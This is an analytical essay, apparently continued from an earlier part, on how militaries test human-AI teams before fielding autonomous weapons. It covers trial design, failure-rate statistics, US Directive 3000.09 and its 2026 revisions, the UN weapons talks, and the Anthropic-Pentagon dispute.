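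A better study might follow 36 crews for six months. Twenty-four would use the software, and the other 12 would do the same work without it to show how much skills and morale change anyway.

| Time | Event | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Normal work, after initial training | Scores for people alone, software alone and the team |
| Week 8 | Three days of long shifts | Errors corrected and right answers spoiled, early and late in each shift |
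| Week 12 | Half the software crews receive an update | Team scores and trust the day before, the day after and weekly until they settle |
| Week 16 | The other half receive it | The same |
| Week 20 | Every crew loses a member, and drone crews lose a third of their drones | Time to return to the earlier score |
| Week 24 | Organisers cut communications and supplier support for two days | Share of normal performance that remains |
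| Week 26 | Normal work | The week 2 tests again, with new cases |

Staggering the update lets researchers compare crews that have it with crews that don't yet. Confidential health surveys would run monthly until a year after the study. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends occasional tests without AI, or with a fixed model, to separate changes in the person from changes in the machine. At the end of the study, the crews should therefore also work a set of cases with the original version of the AI, even if the unit no longer uses it.

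Each measurement needs enough machine errors to be reliable. If a crew corrects 14 of 20 errors, its estimated correction rate is 70%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a drop to 60% could easily be chance. With 100 errors, the standard error falls below five points, but a machine that is right 90% of the time takes about 1,000 proposals to make that many. Adding errors would save time but might make operators unusually alert, so it would be better to pool results from several crews and leave the error rate at its normal level.

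## How teams are tested before use, and what the tests can show

Militaries use test and evaluation to find out what a system can do and how it fails, before and during use. The Pentagon usually tests a system during development and then, once it is more mature, under near-operational conditions. The main difficulty in testing human-machine teams is running enough trials. Serious failures may be rare, so finding them can take thousands of trials, but a military can seldom get more than a few dozen people to take part.

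### Why testing the algorithm is not enough

Engineers test an algorithm by giving it cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This takes few resources, and they can repeat it overnight. But the test ends when the software produces an answer, before anyone has read, believed or acted on it.

A medical example in the National Academies report shows how much controlled tests can miss. Software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The causes were conditions in the clinics, which researchers discovered only by going there.

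U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, alongside coding errors, jamming and decoys. Testing the algorithm alone can't find human error or faulty interaction. It can also lead buyers to choose the wrong product, because a team using a 95% accurate machine may perform worse than one using a 90% accurate machine.

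At the Seoul summit in September 2024, David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and four other speakers wanted militaries to change what they mean by the "system" they are testing. Helmer argued that the system includes the people whose actions affect its performance. Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory added that testers have to consider the users' training, their understanding of the machine and their ability to step in when needed.

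### A team test from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to field software that finds artillery targets in drone video and proposes them to a two-person crew, which approves or rejects each one.

Testers first define the task and the conditions, including which targets count, the terrain and weather, how many proposals arrive per hour and how long a shift lasts. The National Academies committee calls this the "context of use" and recommends watching and interviewing people who do the job. If radio calls normally interrupt a crew every few minutes, they should interrupt it in the test too. A narrow definition is fine as long as the army uses the team only in those conditions, but good results in open desert are weak evidence of how the team will do in a town.

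Next, the testers need baseline scores for the crew alone and the software alone to compare with the team's score, all with the same time limit. A crew can't fairly judge the same video twice, so the testers need two equally difficult sets of cases. Half the crews use the software on the first set and half on the second, and the order also varies, so that gains from practice or an easier set aren't mistaken for a benefit of the software.

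The test crews should resemble the soldiers who will use the software, including recently trained ones. If the army plans to give users two days of training, the crews should get two days as well. The developer's engineers should stay out of the room, because a crew in combat can't ask them what a warning means.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries", so the test also needs an enemy. Soldiers could play this role, free to try decoys, jam the video link partway through an attack and repeat whatever works. Small changes can fool a machine. The National Academies committee describes a Tesla that sped up to 85 miles an hour in a 35 mph zone because of a little tape on a sign. The committee also cites a method from Gorman and colleagues (2019) for measuring how people and machines behave before, during and after a disturbance. Testers could use it to measure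 how long the crew takes to recover from the jamming.

Testers can subject a crew to noise, sleep loss and time pressure, but they can't ethically make it fear for its life. Teams are therefore likely to perform somewhat worse in combat than in even a demanding test.

For each case, testers should record the software's proposal separately from what the crew looked at, what it decided and when. Suppose the crew attacks a decoy. The software may have labelled it a launcher with high confidence, marked it as doubtful in a part of the screen the crew doesn't read, or rejected it and been overruled. The final score is the same in all three cases, but the first calls for better software, the second for a better display and the third probably for better training.

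Testers should set pass criteria before the first trial. The National Academies committee distinguishes a measure, such as the share of decoys attacked, from a metric, which is a threshold on that measure, such as 2%. If testers choose the threshold after seeing the results of an expensive trial, they will be under pressure to choose one that the team has met. They should also set a limit for the worst conditions, since a team can have a good average and still fail whenever it is foggy. Directive 3000.09 aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no numbers, but makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

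The last step is to test again when something changes. After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires further testing of any change to confirm that critical safety features still work. The National Academies committee wants user tests before each update. These are most important when the update changes what users see or how the machine behaves. The committee concedes that someone still has to define which changes are large enough to matter. A workable compromise might be to automatically run every update on a fixed set of old cases, and bring crews back for testing if the software starts making different mistakes.

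Boardman expects some retesting to happen quickly and in the theatre of war, because the environment can change as well as the software. Helmer noted that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when the design is hard to change. Even a rough early trial with six soldiers and a prototype could reveal an unreadable display while it is still easy to fix.

### Many trials, few people

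The central problem in the Seoul session was that AI and people need incompatible kinds of test. Testers typically run AI through a massive number of cases because it will be used in many different situations. But Helmer and colleagues wrote that for most systems, testers might get only "tens of test participants", each of whom can do only a few cases.

The session also polled its audience. About a fifth worked mainly in testing, and the rest had backgrounds such as law, diplomacy, arms control and defence policy. More than half agreed that human-centred testing of military AI means operators test systems in realistic conditions before use, and testers evaluate how effective the systems are with those operators. But more people rejected than accepted the statement that "human performance is measured when using AI-enabled systems".

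These answers are hard to reconcile, because measuring how effective a system is with its operators requires measuring what the operators do. Some respondents may have been describing what testing should involve, and others what militaries do now. The poll was also informal and taken at one event, so it is weak evidence of what policymakers think. But if people who write rules for military AI don't see human performance as part of a test, they are unlikely to ask for it to be measured.

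The audience also preferred not to spend time on mathematics, although the shortage of trials is mainly a mathematical problem. Suppose a team fails in a fraction *q* of its trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

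(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *q*, the solution is approximately *q* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a team with a 1% failure rate would do this well | Crew time at three minutes per trial |
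|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 74% | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 5% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Practically zero | 150 hours |

Thirty trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, and lowering this upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so testers would then need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to reach 0.1%. They should decide before the test whether they will continue after a failure.

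For our artillery crew, 3,000 trials may be practical, because 30 crews could each do 100 in five hours. But testing a pilot with drone wingmen that many times would take 3,000 flying hours if each trial were a one-hour flight, not counting the hours flown by the aircraft that play the enemy.

The artillery trials also aren't fully independent, because a crew that misunderstands the display will probably misunderstand it repeatedly. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* is how similar a crew's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 trials per crew and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.6%. The testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test without any failures, so they would have to take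 it from earlier tests or guess.

All the trials also use the same software. If none of the 3,000 cases includes fog, a record with no failures provides no evidence about performance in fog. The bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of situations in the test, and an enemy will try to create a different mix.

Helmer and colleagues said that nobody had yet demonstrated a way around the shortage of human trials. It can help, though, to measure the software's error rate and the crews' rate of missing those errors separately. Suppose testers run the software by itself on 100,000 cases and find that it is wrong in 1% of them. They then give crews 200 of these errors, mixed in with correct proposals, and the crews miss 20, or 10%. At those rates, about 0.1% of all cases would end in an error that nobody caught. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the figure is probably between 0.06%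 and 0.14%.

At the normal error rate of 1%, the crews would have to review 20,000 proposals to see 200 errors, which would take 1,000 hours. Raising the error rate to 10% cuts this to 100 hours, but the extra errors will probably keep crews more alert than usual and make the team look better than it is. The testers also have to count the correct proposals that crews reject.

### What simulation can add

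Simulation lets testers create situations that would be too dangerous, expensive or rare to test in real life, such as 20 missiles approaching a ship, or an ambulance stopping next to a launcher one second before impact. It also lets them give every crew exactly the same situation, which is nearly impossible in a field exercise.

Testers can put real people in a simulated battle, but the number of people available still limits the number of trials. To run thousands of team trials cheaply, testers would have to simulate the operators too. Helmer and colleagues called effective modelling and simulation "highly desirable", but wrote that it was not yet achievable "in any validated manner".

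Validation means checking that the simulation predicts what happens in reality. Testers could compare simulated operators with real ones on 50 ordinary cases and might find a close match. But they want the simulation for rare cases, such as a tired operator approving a convincing decoy. Checking those predictions would require testing many real operators on the same rare cases, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

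A simulation also includes only what its designers thought of. The National Academies committee considered simulation suitable for basic research, but wanted more realistic testing as research gets closer to practical use. It warned that a test environment without real-world uncertainty lacks a critical element, and suggested disaster response as a possible substitute for some military operations. Rescue teams face real confusion, broken communications and time pressure.

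Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. If simulated crews keep attacking a certain kind of decoy, the army can build that decoy and try it on a few real crews. But real crews might still attack a decoy that simulated crews never attack. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible to check software changes. This seems sensible as long as tests with people follow when the team's job changes.

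### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, unless they are exempt. Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

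At the first review, officials mostly look at the design and plans. They check, for instance, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for new instructions if it can't. They also check that realistic tests are planned.

The second review requires evidence about the team. The officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. A developer can't demonstrate this with an accuracy score. The officials also check that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

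The directive doesn't require testers to compare the team's performance with that of people alone or the machine alone, and it doesn't specify how many crews or trials a demonstration needs. Thirty successful trials with one experienced crew might be enough, depending on the reviewer.

Many teams also never reach the senior reviews. A wingman that attacks only targets its pilot has selected is exempt because it is semi-autonomous. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt too. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon system, and Just Security found it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. The staff officer's team may therefore face the least scrutiny under this directive, even though teams of this kind helped choose thousands of targets in the Iran war.

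The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch called a significant loophole. The Congressional Research Service says the defense act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The Pentagon must do so within 30 days and include its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to legislative text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

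Little public evidence shows how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the process. Until 2029, the Pentagon must report to Congress each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so members of the defense committees may know more than the public.

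Legal review is a separate requirement. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. If a weapon relies on an operator to spot civilians, lawyers can't judge well whether it is lawful without knowing how often operators spot them. Some of the audience in Seoul wanted to learn how testing contributes to legal reviews, which suggests that the connection isn't obvious even to specialists.

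Britain's policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, it sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". These standards describe what people do, so evidence that a system meets them has to include people. Testers would have to translate "appropriate" into something measurable, such as the share of the system's unlawful proposals that an operator stops in time.

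The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, is not binding. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it. Helmer and colleagues describe it as calling on those states to develop appropriate measures at relevant stages of an AI system's life. Each state can therefore decide whether those measures include a test of the team.

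The 2024 Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit, mentions "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols", training programmes, exercises and continuous monitoring. However, the passage Conroy quoted commits states only to further discussions about developing such measures. Conroy argued that states need to test AI with human operators if they want to use it responsibly in the way the Blueprint describes. This conclusion is reasonable, but the passage does not oblige states to do such testing.

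Harjani expected politics to shape any future standards. Countries may care more about who wrote a standard than about what it requires, and interest groups within a military will compete over how to apply it. Harjani thought full agreement between militaries was unrealistic, but hoped they would at least follow the more widely accepted standards.

### Changes to American testing in 2025 and 2026

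The United States has been changing its rules to field AI faster. Kane and Chaudhry trace the effort to an April 2025 executive order that streamlined defence purchasing. In January 2026 the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law. The strategy also required the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

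The White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 in a June 2026 memorandum, arguing that "undue bureaucracy" imposed by earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI and kept the best technology from American forces. It added that competitors had meanwhile developed their own AI with little regard for human oversight. Delay can do harm, since the warning tool that reportedly saved aircraft over Iran could not have done so if it had still been in testing.

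The memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Some of these methods may remain classified. The memorandum defines reliability and robustness as properties of a system, so an agency could try to establish both by testing software alone. Controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is harder to test without people.

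Kane and Chaudhry say the removal of many old barriers is long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that rushing can backfire, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has studied, and then work around it.

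They criticise the memorandum for not directing money to assurance or naming an office responsible for it. The criticism is only partly fair, since the memorandum names the officials who must produce the test methods. But it doesn't say who will do the testing, which is the expensive part.

The 30-day deadline leaves little time to test for rare failures. To finish 3,000 team trials, crews would have to complete 100 a day from the day the model came out, with no time to train the crews or analyse the results. That may not matter for a model that summarises routine documents. The Pentagon could meet the deadline for such uses and require a longer test before the same model helps choose targets.

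Many of the AI provisions in the 2026 defense act aim to speed up adoption, but the act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians under a quick revision of the directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set testing criteria and require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would make it much easier to tell the machine's errors from the crew's. Such a law would be harder to undo than the directive, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements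 set by law.

The draft makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A smaller office would probably first cut trials with real crews, aircraft and a capable opposing force, because they cost far more than running software on stored cases.

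## The case for assessing teams before fielding fully autonomous weapons

Before armed forces let AI attack without supervision, they could use it in teams for a while, with people approving its proposals, and learn how it fails. The argument that they should do this has four premises:

1. A machine's failures in war become known only when people use it under realistic conditions.
2. A human-machine team can reveal these failures while a person can still stop some of them.
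3. A fully autonomous weapon removes that check, and can repeat one error many times.
4. Waiting for the assessment costs less than the harm it avoids.

If all four are true, armed forces should assess teams on performance, risk and sustainability before they field fully autonomous weapons.

This argument combines the views of several people, some of whom might reject parts of it. The National Academies committee and Helmer and colleagues come close to the premise about realistic conditions, but they did not claim that only realistic tests find failures. Jensen and Sharp's case for overrides supports the idea that a person can stop some errors, but they were writing about weapons that were already fully autonomous. None of them proposed using a team to test a machine before it operates alone.

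*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) comes closest to the premise about losing the human check. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgment of trained troops. He did not oppose them in principle, and thought they might prove critical for national defence. The point about repeated errors isn't in the statement, and comes from the fact that many units can run the same software.

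The premise about the disadvantages of waiting is the hardest to attribute. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which suggests he thought some delay would be worthwhile, but he did not estimate how large the disadvantages would be.

### What realistic use can reveal

The word "only" makes the first premise too strong. Ordinary tests find many failures, such as the Air Force software that recommended infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. People can also draw the wrong conclusions from realistic use, as the US Army did from Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War before the shoot-downs of 2003.

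The strong version also undermines the rest of the argument. If a machine's failures show up only under the conditions in which it will be used, then operating it with a crew isn't a realistic test of how it would perform without one. The only way to learn how a fully autonomous weapon fails would then be to field it, which is the opposite of what the argument recommends.

The case for assessing teams first needs only a weaker premise, that realistic use reveals important failures other tests miss. There is good evidence for this, but the premise doesn't settle how much we can learn from a team about the machine alone.

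### Scoring proposals before anyone sees them

Team results are a poor guide to how the machine would act alone, because people filter its proposals. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong. The crew stops 80 of the wrong ones and also rejects 70 of the good ones, so it carries out 850 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. An assessor who looks only at the attacks carried out finds an error rate of 2.4%, but without the crew it would have been 10%.

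The remedy is to have the software log each proposal, along with the time, its confidence and the sensor data, before showing it to the crew. Later, graders who don't know what the crew decided mark each proposal right or wrong. Their marks give the machine's own error rate, and comparing the proposals with the crew's decisions shows where the crew improved on the machine and where it made things worse.

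The graders need to know the right answers, which is easy in an exercise because the organisers placed the targets. In war, somebody may investigate an attack afterwards, but when the crew rejects a target, there is no attack to investigate, and a rejected lorry drives away. If the graders score only the accepted proposals, they will get the 2.4% figure again. They therefore also need to check a random sample of the rejected ones, for example by having a drone follow the lorry. A sample of 50 from the 150 rejections should contain about 27 errors, which scales up to the roughly 80 that the crew stopped.

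The armed force will have to do this assessment itself, because the supplier may not be able to. The military's version of Claude records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

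A log also grows quickly, reaching 3,000 proposals in 50 hours if the software makes 60 an hour, whether or not the crew has time to check them all properly. Having that many proposals helps people find rare failures, which can take thousands of trials to detect. But people still have to spend time grading the proposals, and those about similar targets tend to be wrong together.

Even a well-graded log leaves several things out:

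- The log has no entry when the machine fails to notice something. Testers can partly fix this by going through the sensor recordings and looking for targets, or civilians, that the software missed.
- Developers may set the software to propose doubtful targets because they expect a person to check them. An autonomous version would need a stricter threshold, so graders should also score only the proposals that would have passed it.
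- The crew influences what the machine sees. If the operator keeps the camera away from a village, the log says little about how the software would behave there.
- An enemy who knows that a person is watching won't bother with decoys that only software would fall for. Once the person is gone, those decoys become worth building.

The most serious gap in a log of the weapon's proposals is that it provides good evidence about first mistakes but poor evidence about those that could follow. When a crew stops a wrong attack, the log records one error. Acting alone, the weapon would have carried out the attack, people would have run towards the wounded, and the weapon would then have had to decide whether to attack them too. It might have recognised them as civilians, or it might have attacked again. The log can't show which, because the crew stopped the first attack and the crowd never formed.

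Testers can narrow this gap by running the autonomous version on a firing range, where its attacks have consequences but nobody is in danger. They could also send it over the battlefield with its weapon disconnected and record what it would have attacked. Both test the machine alone, so they go beyond assessing the team. The second premise is therefore only partly right, because assessing a team can show that the machine isn't ready to work alone but can't fully show that it is.

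### When the person is the weaker member

The third premise holds only if the person is a useful check, but as machines improve, fewer people will be able to make the results more accurate. The same assessment could then support autonomy.

But accuracy isn't quite the right measure for a weapon, because it counts a wrongful attack and a missed target as equal errors. Suppose software proposes 10,000 attacks and 99% are right. The crew stops 30 of the 100 wrong attacks but also rejects 3% of the good ones, which is 297 missed targets. Accuracy alone would favour removing the crew. With the crew, though, about ten targets are missed for each wrongful attack prevented, so the crew is worth keeping if a wrongful attack is more than about ten times as bad as a missed target. That is clearly true if the wrongful attack would hit a school and the missed target is a parked lorry, but much less clear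 if the missed target is a launcher about to fire on a barracks.

If the crew stopped only two of the 100 wrong attacks, keeping the crew would mean missing about 150 targets for each wrong attack stopped, and the case for removing it would be fairly strong. Anyone who supports the assessment has to accept that it could produce this result.

An assessment could underrate the crew in two ways. First, it could test the crew at too fast a pace. An officer with 20 seconds per target will stop few errors, so the fair comparison is with the best team the military could realistically run. Second, a few weeks of scores may be too short a record to capture cases where the crew knows something the machine doesn't. For example, an operator who hears on the radio that a unit has just surrendered can prevent a whole series of attacks with one phone call.

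The worry about repeated errors supports limiting the number of attacks before somebody reviews the results, rather than requiring a person to approve each one. A crew that approves proposals without examining them can hit 20 wrong buildings of the same type, just as a fully autonomous weapon can. A limit of five attacks between reviews would reduce the 20 to five, with or without individual approval. A weapon under such a limit would still be fully autonomous, because nobody supervises the individual attacks, but it would be considerably less dangerous.

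### What waiting costs

Jamming is the most immediate reason not to wait. When the radio link fails, a drone that needs approval is useless, and the soldiers it was supporting may die. Some attacks also arrive faster than anyone can assess them. A third reason is rivals' progress, which the White House cited in its June 2026 memorandum.

The Pentagon plans to move soon. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that the new command would be the military's 12th combatant command, the top level of command for operations. According to Vincent, guidance with near-term deadlines followed two months after the proposal.

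An invented example shows how the fourth premise depends on the chance of a serious fault. Suppose an autonomous drone would save ten soldiers' lives a month on a jammed front, so that 60 soldiers would die during a six-month assessment whom the drone would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the drone has a serious fault that would kill 500 people before anyone corrected it, and that the assessment has an 80% chance of finding the fault. On average, the assessment would save 0.2 × 0.8 × 500 = 80 lives, so it would be worth the wait. If the chance of a fault were only 10%, the assessment would save 40 lives, fewer than the 60 lost during the delay. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they will differ between weapons. It is also debatable whether a commander should count every life equally.

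An armed force can reduce the disadvantages of waiting, though. It can assess a team in exercises, where the link works, while giving its drones limited orders for when the link fails, such as permission to attack one target that a pilot has already chosen. It can also start with uses in which errors do little harm.

A better objection is that some weapons must act very fast. If an incoming missile leaves four seconds to react, a person in the team can't stop much either, so assessing the team reveals little about the value of a human check. For these weapons, it makes more sense to test the machine on a range and limit where crews may use it, as navies do with the Goalkeeper.

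The point about rivals depends on how well their weapons work. A rival gains little from a weapon that attacks its own troops, and the memorandum gives no evidence about the reliability of competitors' systems. It also directs American agencies to prioritise research on reliability and controllability, which implies that both need work even under a policy of faster adoption.

### Weapons already in use, and weapons no test could license

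One might object that it is too late to assess teams before fielding. Naval guns have fired on missiles without individual approval for decades, and some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack by themselves. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". Van Rooijen meant this as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly.

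Because of this objection, the argument needs a narrower conclusion, that armed forces should assess teams before they extend autonomy to a new kind of target or place. We learn very little about a drone that looks for soldiers in a town from using a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. Weapons already in use should also have produced records that somebody could score, if the armed forces that own the weapons allow it.

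A deeper objection is that some autonomous weapons are wrong however well they perform. Schwarz and Renic, for example, object on moral grounds to programming a weapon in advance. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people, according to the legal news site Jurist. If they are right, a testing programme could do harm by giving the impression that a weapon only needs to pass to be acceptable.

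Someone who judges weapons by their results would reply that it makes no difference to a dead civilian whether an officer or a program chose the target. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, so governments have to answer the moral question before the technical one. Schwarz and Renic's objection doesn't cover every weapon, since shooting down a missile doesn't kill anyone in the way that worries them. It does cover some teams, because if the wrong is killing a person without anyone really judging that case, an officer who approves the attack in 20 seconds hardly puts it right.

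### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol.

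Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections.

Løvold, whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, described how the wording weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference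 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft it. States will decide only afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

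These talks have not yet obliged anyone to assess a team before fielding an autonomous weapon. The experts could add such a duty to their draft. The United States might accept it more readily than a ban, because its own directive already requires realistic testing. But other states would struggle to verify compliance, since armed forces keep their test results secret. Russia or the United States could also still veto the text.

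### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about who decides when AI is reliable enough for a fully autonomous weapon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

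Amodei argued that the technology wasn't ready and that the guardrails it would need "don't exist today". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the Pentagon that this judgment came from Anthropic's training and testing of Claude. The public statement gives no error rates.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called its demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising military operations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operational decisions. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Amodei acknowledged in his statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions,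 and denied that Anthropic had ever tried to impose ad hoc limits on the use of its technology.

Neither side said it wanted such a weapon at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Parnell as saying the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But US policy doesn't prohibit these weapons, so "all lawful uses" would have let the Pentagon change its mind without asking Anthropic.

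On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth had the company designated a "supply chain risk", which excludes it from work on national security systems. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation.

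Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, the district court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company could not access or change a model once the military had deployed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

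The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

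Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Constantin reports that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of that work had moved, and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

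The dispute has not produced any public evidence on whether AI is reliable enough to attack without supervision. Anthropic's limit existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor see whether the military kept to it. Changing suppliers removed the limit, but a competitor's model may have the same weaknesses. The June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. That is reasonable during combat, but it leaves the Pentagon as the main judge of its own weapons' reliability, which makes its assessments more important.

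### A decision rule

An armed force could adopt a rule that it removes the person only for a specified type of target, place and length of time, and only after it has settled that the use is lawful and morally acceptable. The results must then support removal on each of performance, risk and sustainability, since a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

| | For removing the person | Against | Neither way |
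|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The machine alone makes no more wrongful attacks than the best realistic team, and misses no more legitimate targets | People stop serious errors at an acceptable cost in missed targets | A high team score, or a low one that nobody has explained |
| Risk | Total expected harm is no higher at the number of attacks the weapon would really make, and a limit stops repeated errors | One fault can spoil many attacks before anyone notices | Safer operators, if they already work far from the fighting |
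| Sustainability | The machine alone keeps its results through updates, jamming and new decoys | Its results drop after such changes, and people are the ones who notice | Tired or overloaded operators, until somebody has tried shorter shifts or fewer proposals |

A low team score is not initially evidence for or against fully autonomous weapons, because the machine may be causing the poor performance. Faster decisions matter only if they lead to more legitimate targets hit or fewer people killed.

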